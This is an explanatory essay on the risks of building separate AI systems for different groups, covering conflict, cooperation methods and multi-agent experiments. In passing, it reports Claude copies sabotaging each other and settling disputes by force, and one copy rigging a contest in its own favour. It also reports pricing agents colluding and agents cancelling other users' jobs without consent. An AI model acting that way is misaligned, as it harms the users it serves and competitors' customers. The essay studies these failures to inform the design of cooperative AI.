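Building several AIs can do harm even when each group gets a system it likes. Conitzer and colleagues warn that this may separate people needlessly, may not fit existing institutions, and may lead to conflict between the AIs. They discuss each danger in only a sentence or two.

### Separating people who could have shared

Friends don't need to split up for dinner if they care more about eating together than about the food. Suppose six of ten friends prefer Chinese food and four prefer Indian, and each gains two points from eating their favourite and one point from each companion at their table. If they split up, the six get seven points each and the four get five. If everyone eats Chinese food, the six get 11 points each and the four get nine. Even the minority would rather stay together, although the friends would disagree 60–40 in a vote on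 the food alone.

Human feedback for AI has the same gap, because annotators tell developers which response they prefer but not what they would give up to share a system with other people. A developer could therefore find two clear groups in the feedback and still have no good reason to separate them.

People who stop sharing an AI can lose the benefit of each other's data, which is why a small group in Donahue and Kleinberg's example did worse alone than in the shared model. They may also lose contact with people who think differently. Nobody seems to have measured that second loss by comparing one shared system with several separate ones, and Conitzer and colleagues support their warning about it only with the dinner example. The warning is reasonable, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. For chatbots the risk seems modest, because people who regret a split can go back to a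 shared system as long as someone still runs one.

### Decisions that apply to everyone

The diners can split up because each table gets its own meal, but some government decisions have a single result for the whole country. If an agency used AI to help set the legal limit for a pollutant in drinking water, supporters of a strict limit and supporters of a loose one couldn't each get the limit they wanted. Two systems would produce two recommendations, and officials would still have to choose one or combine them.

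Other decisions concern one person at a time, such as whether to approve a claim for disability benefits. An agency could run a separate system for each group of claimants. But two people with the same medical history might then get different answers because they belonged to different groups, which would be hard to defend as equal treatment.

This objection applies only to splits that cut across existing institutions. Each US state could have its own system for decisions that states already make separately, and one system per country would also follow existing borders.

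Since 2025, the US federal government has set a common standard for the language models it buys, without choosing a single model. That July, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, then issued a memo on carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the memo, every language model an agency buys must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on applying the principles to its own purchases. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

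Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This limited room for individual users resembles Gârbacea's bounded personalisation.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since adopted softer wording for its own contracts. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the new clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may test the models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.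 The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

So the government seeks uniformity through a standard that models from competing companies can all meet. The executive branch wrote that standard itself. GSA invited public comments on its clause, but nobody combined citizens' preferences by a stated rule, which is what Conitzer and colleagues would like. Two accurate and neutral models could both meet the standard and still disagree about a borderline disability claim. To decide such claims consistently, an agency would need one system, or at least one detailed set of criteria, for all claimants.

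### When two well-aligned AIs conflict

Different groups' AIs may have to deal with each other, whereas two groups can eat in different restaurants without affecting each other. Suppose AI A and AI B do research for different groups, and each holds data that the other could use. If an AI shares its data, its own group loses one point and the other group gains two. If neither AI shares, each group has one point. In the table, the first number is for A's group and the second is for B's.

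| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's group gets one more point if A withholds its data, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold, and each group gets one point instead of the two it would have gotten if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI makes the best choice for its own group given what the other does, so neither is badly aligned. A single system that served both groups and counted their points equally would share the data in both directions, for a total of four points.

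The two groups could face this dilemma even if they agreed about morality and politics, because it arises from the payoffs. But two systems that differ only in how formally they speak may never face it. Whether separate systems clash therefore depends less on how far their values differ than on whether one group's gain is another's loss.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test of AIs with incompatible goals. Researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one copy had settled the conflict by force. But most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were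 still unsettled after four hours.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the copies agreed to a performance contest between the languages. In one run, the copy working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losing copies gave up the tasks their users had set. A truce like this prevents further damage, but some users don't get what they asked for.

### What helps AIs cooperate

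Conitzer and colleagues hope that research on cooperative AI will help prevent such encounters from ending badly. Two of them, Emanuel Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer, have since helped test several methods for encouraging cooperation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Six language models from four developers played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games in every combination, each told to maximise its own points. Without any of these methods, all the models except the older GPT-4o chose the selfish option almost every time.

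The researchers then tried four ways to encourage cooperation. In the table, 0% is the result if everyone acts selfishly and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most points.

| Method | How it works | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The models play once | 7% | 2% |
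| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Players change partners but see their new partner's record | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published plan decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% | 100% |

A contract works by changing the payoffs. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them withholds its data, it gives two points to the other. Withholding from a partner who shares now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, compared with two for sharing. Sharing with a partner who withholds earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, compared with one for withholding. Each AI now does better by sharing, whatever the other does.

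Repetition encourages sharing because a player who withholds risks retaliation in later rounds. In the experiments, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. If A and B always share, each can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. If A withholds in the first round, it gets three points. If B then never shares again, A can expect four more rounds at one point each, for a total of seven.

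Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four methods can sustain cooperation among purely selfish players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputation records are detailed enough. But everyone acting selfishly is still an equilibrium, so the methods don't guarantee cooperation.

The poor result for reputation matters because AIs that serve many different groups will often deal with strangers. Cooperation fell from 32% to 23% when the record also covered a partner's earlier partners. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

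Contracts and mediation did better, but someone has to enforce a contract, and both sides have to trust a mediator. Two agencies of one government could arrange this much more easily than two rival governments. Payments also work badly when the dispute is over something one side wouldn't sell, such as a moral principle.

Cooperation between AIs can also hurt other people, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings. Collusion like this would weaken the protection that competition among providers is supposed to give users.

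### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements directly. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, received every user's request. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The study used five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though not every model in every test. It covered 77 scenarios in four environments:

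- Between four and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want to add their fixes to a shared program before a deadline, and there isn't time to test and merge them all.
- Urgent patients need same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic, so staff have to move routine patients and rebook them.
- A group of people place a joint food order or make a joint booking, and one of them has a special request.

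The coordinator did better in all four. For the joint orders and bookings, it met the special request about twice as often as the teams. The table gives the other results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. The last row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

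| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Much of the loss had little to do with hostility. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the merge queue, the teams rarely put the most valuable fixes first. In the joint orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often bought before the message arrived.

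Some agents worked against each other. With the shared budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high total score doesn't mean that every user was treated well.

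Better instructions removed the teams' disadvantage at the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, and the Sonnet 5 team's rose from 65.3% to 91.8%. These results show that separate agents can serve competing users well, but not that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator, because the coordinator's scores come from runs without these instructions.

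Remedies also worked in the other environments. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value, but teams of 16 did not. In the merge queue, teams reached 97% of the best result once they had a lead, knew the release manager's order of priority and had dropped the last fix on the list. For the joint orders and bookings, the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed attempts then succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block.

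These experiments are only indirect evidence about separately aligned systems, because the agents in a team all ran on the same model and differed in whom they served. The results don't show how models trained on different groups' values would treat each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite shared goals, from conflict, where their goals differ. The users in *Worse Together* had competing goals, but many of the failures look more like miscoordination.

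Agents can waste resources because they are alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. In one test, nine jobs were left for the final round, when one server could take six and the other two. After the agents learned that the larger server was working again, every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent chose it, so three jobs failed while the smaller server stood idle. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests out and increased the number of completed jobs. Models trained on different feedback might also crowd together less than copies of one model, so *Worse Together* could overstate this problem with separate systems. It could also understate the harm from conflict, because its agents had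 no differences in trained values.

A coordinator also needs an agreed way to weigh users against each other. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value based on its importance and scored every arrangement against the highest possible total. The agents didn't see these values, but could infer priorities from the deadlines and consequences that users described. At a clinic, most people would agree that urgent patients come first. Nobody has a comparable ranking for Maria and Jonas, who disagree about whether an AI should call a party fascist. Several of the remedies for teams also rely on a common ranking, so people with separate agents still need to aggregate their preferences.

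### How far the paper's verdict goes

Conitzer and colleagues tentatively favor looking for a way to avoid AIs with competing goals, but they leave open whether such a way exists.

Training a single aggregated system would not be enough to prevent competing goals. The copies of Claude that sabotaged each other had identical training, and their goals competed because they had incompatible tasks. To avoid competing goals completely, people would also have to give up agents that act only for them, which seems unlikely now that such agents are useful. The fallback Holliday and co-authors propose, designing the systems so that conflict is less likely, is more practical. Contracts, common priorities and a rule that agents read their messages before acting all improved results in these experiments, although most of them depend on a rule-maker whom every side accepts.
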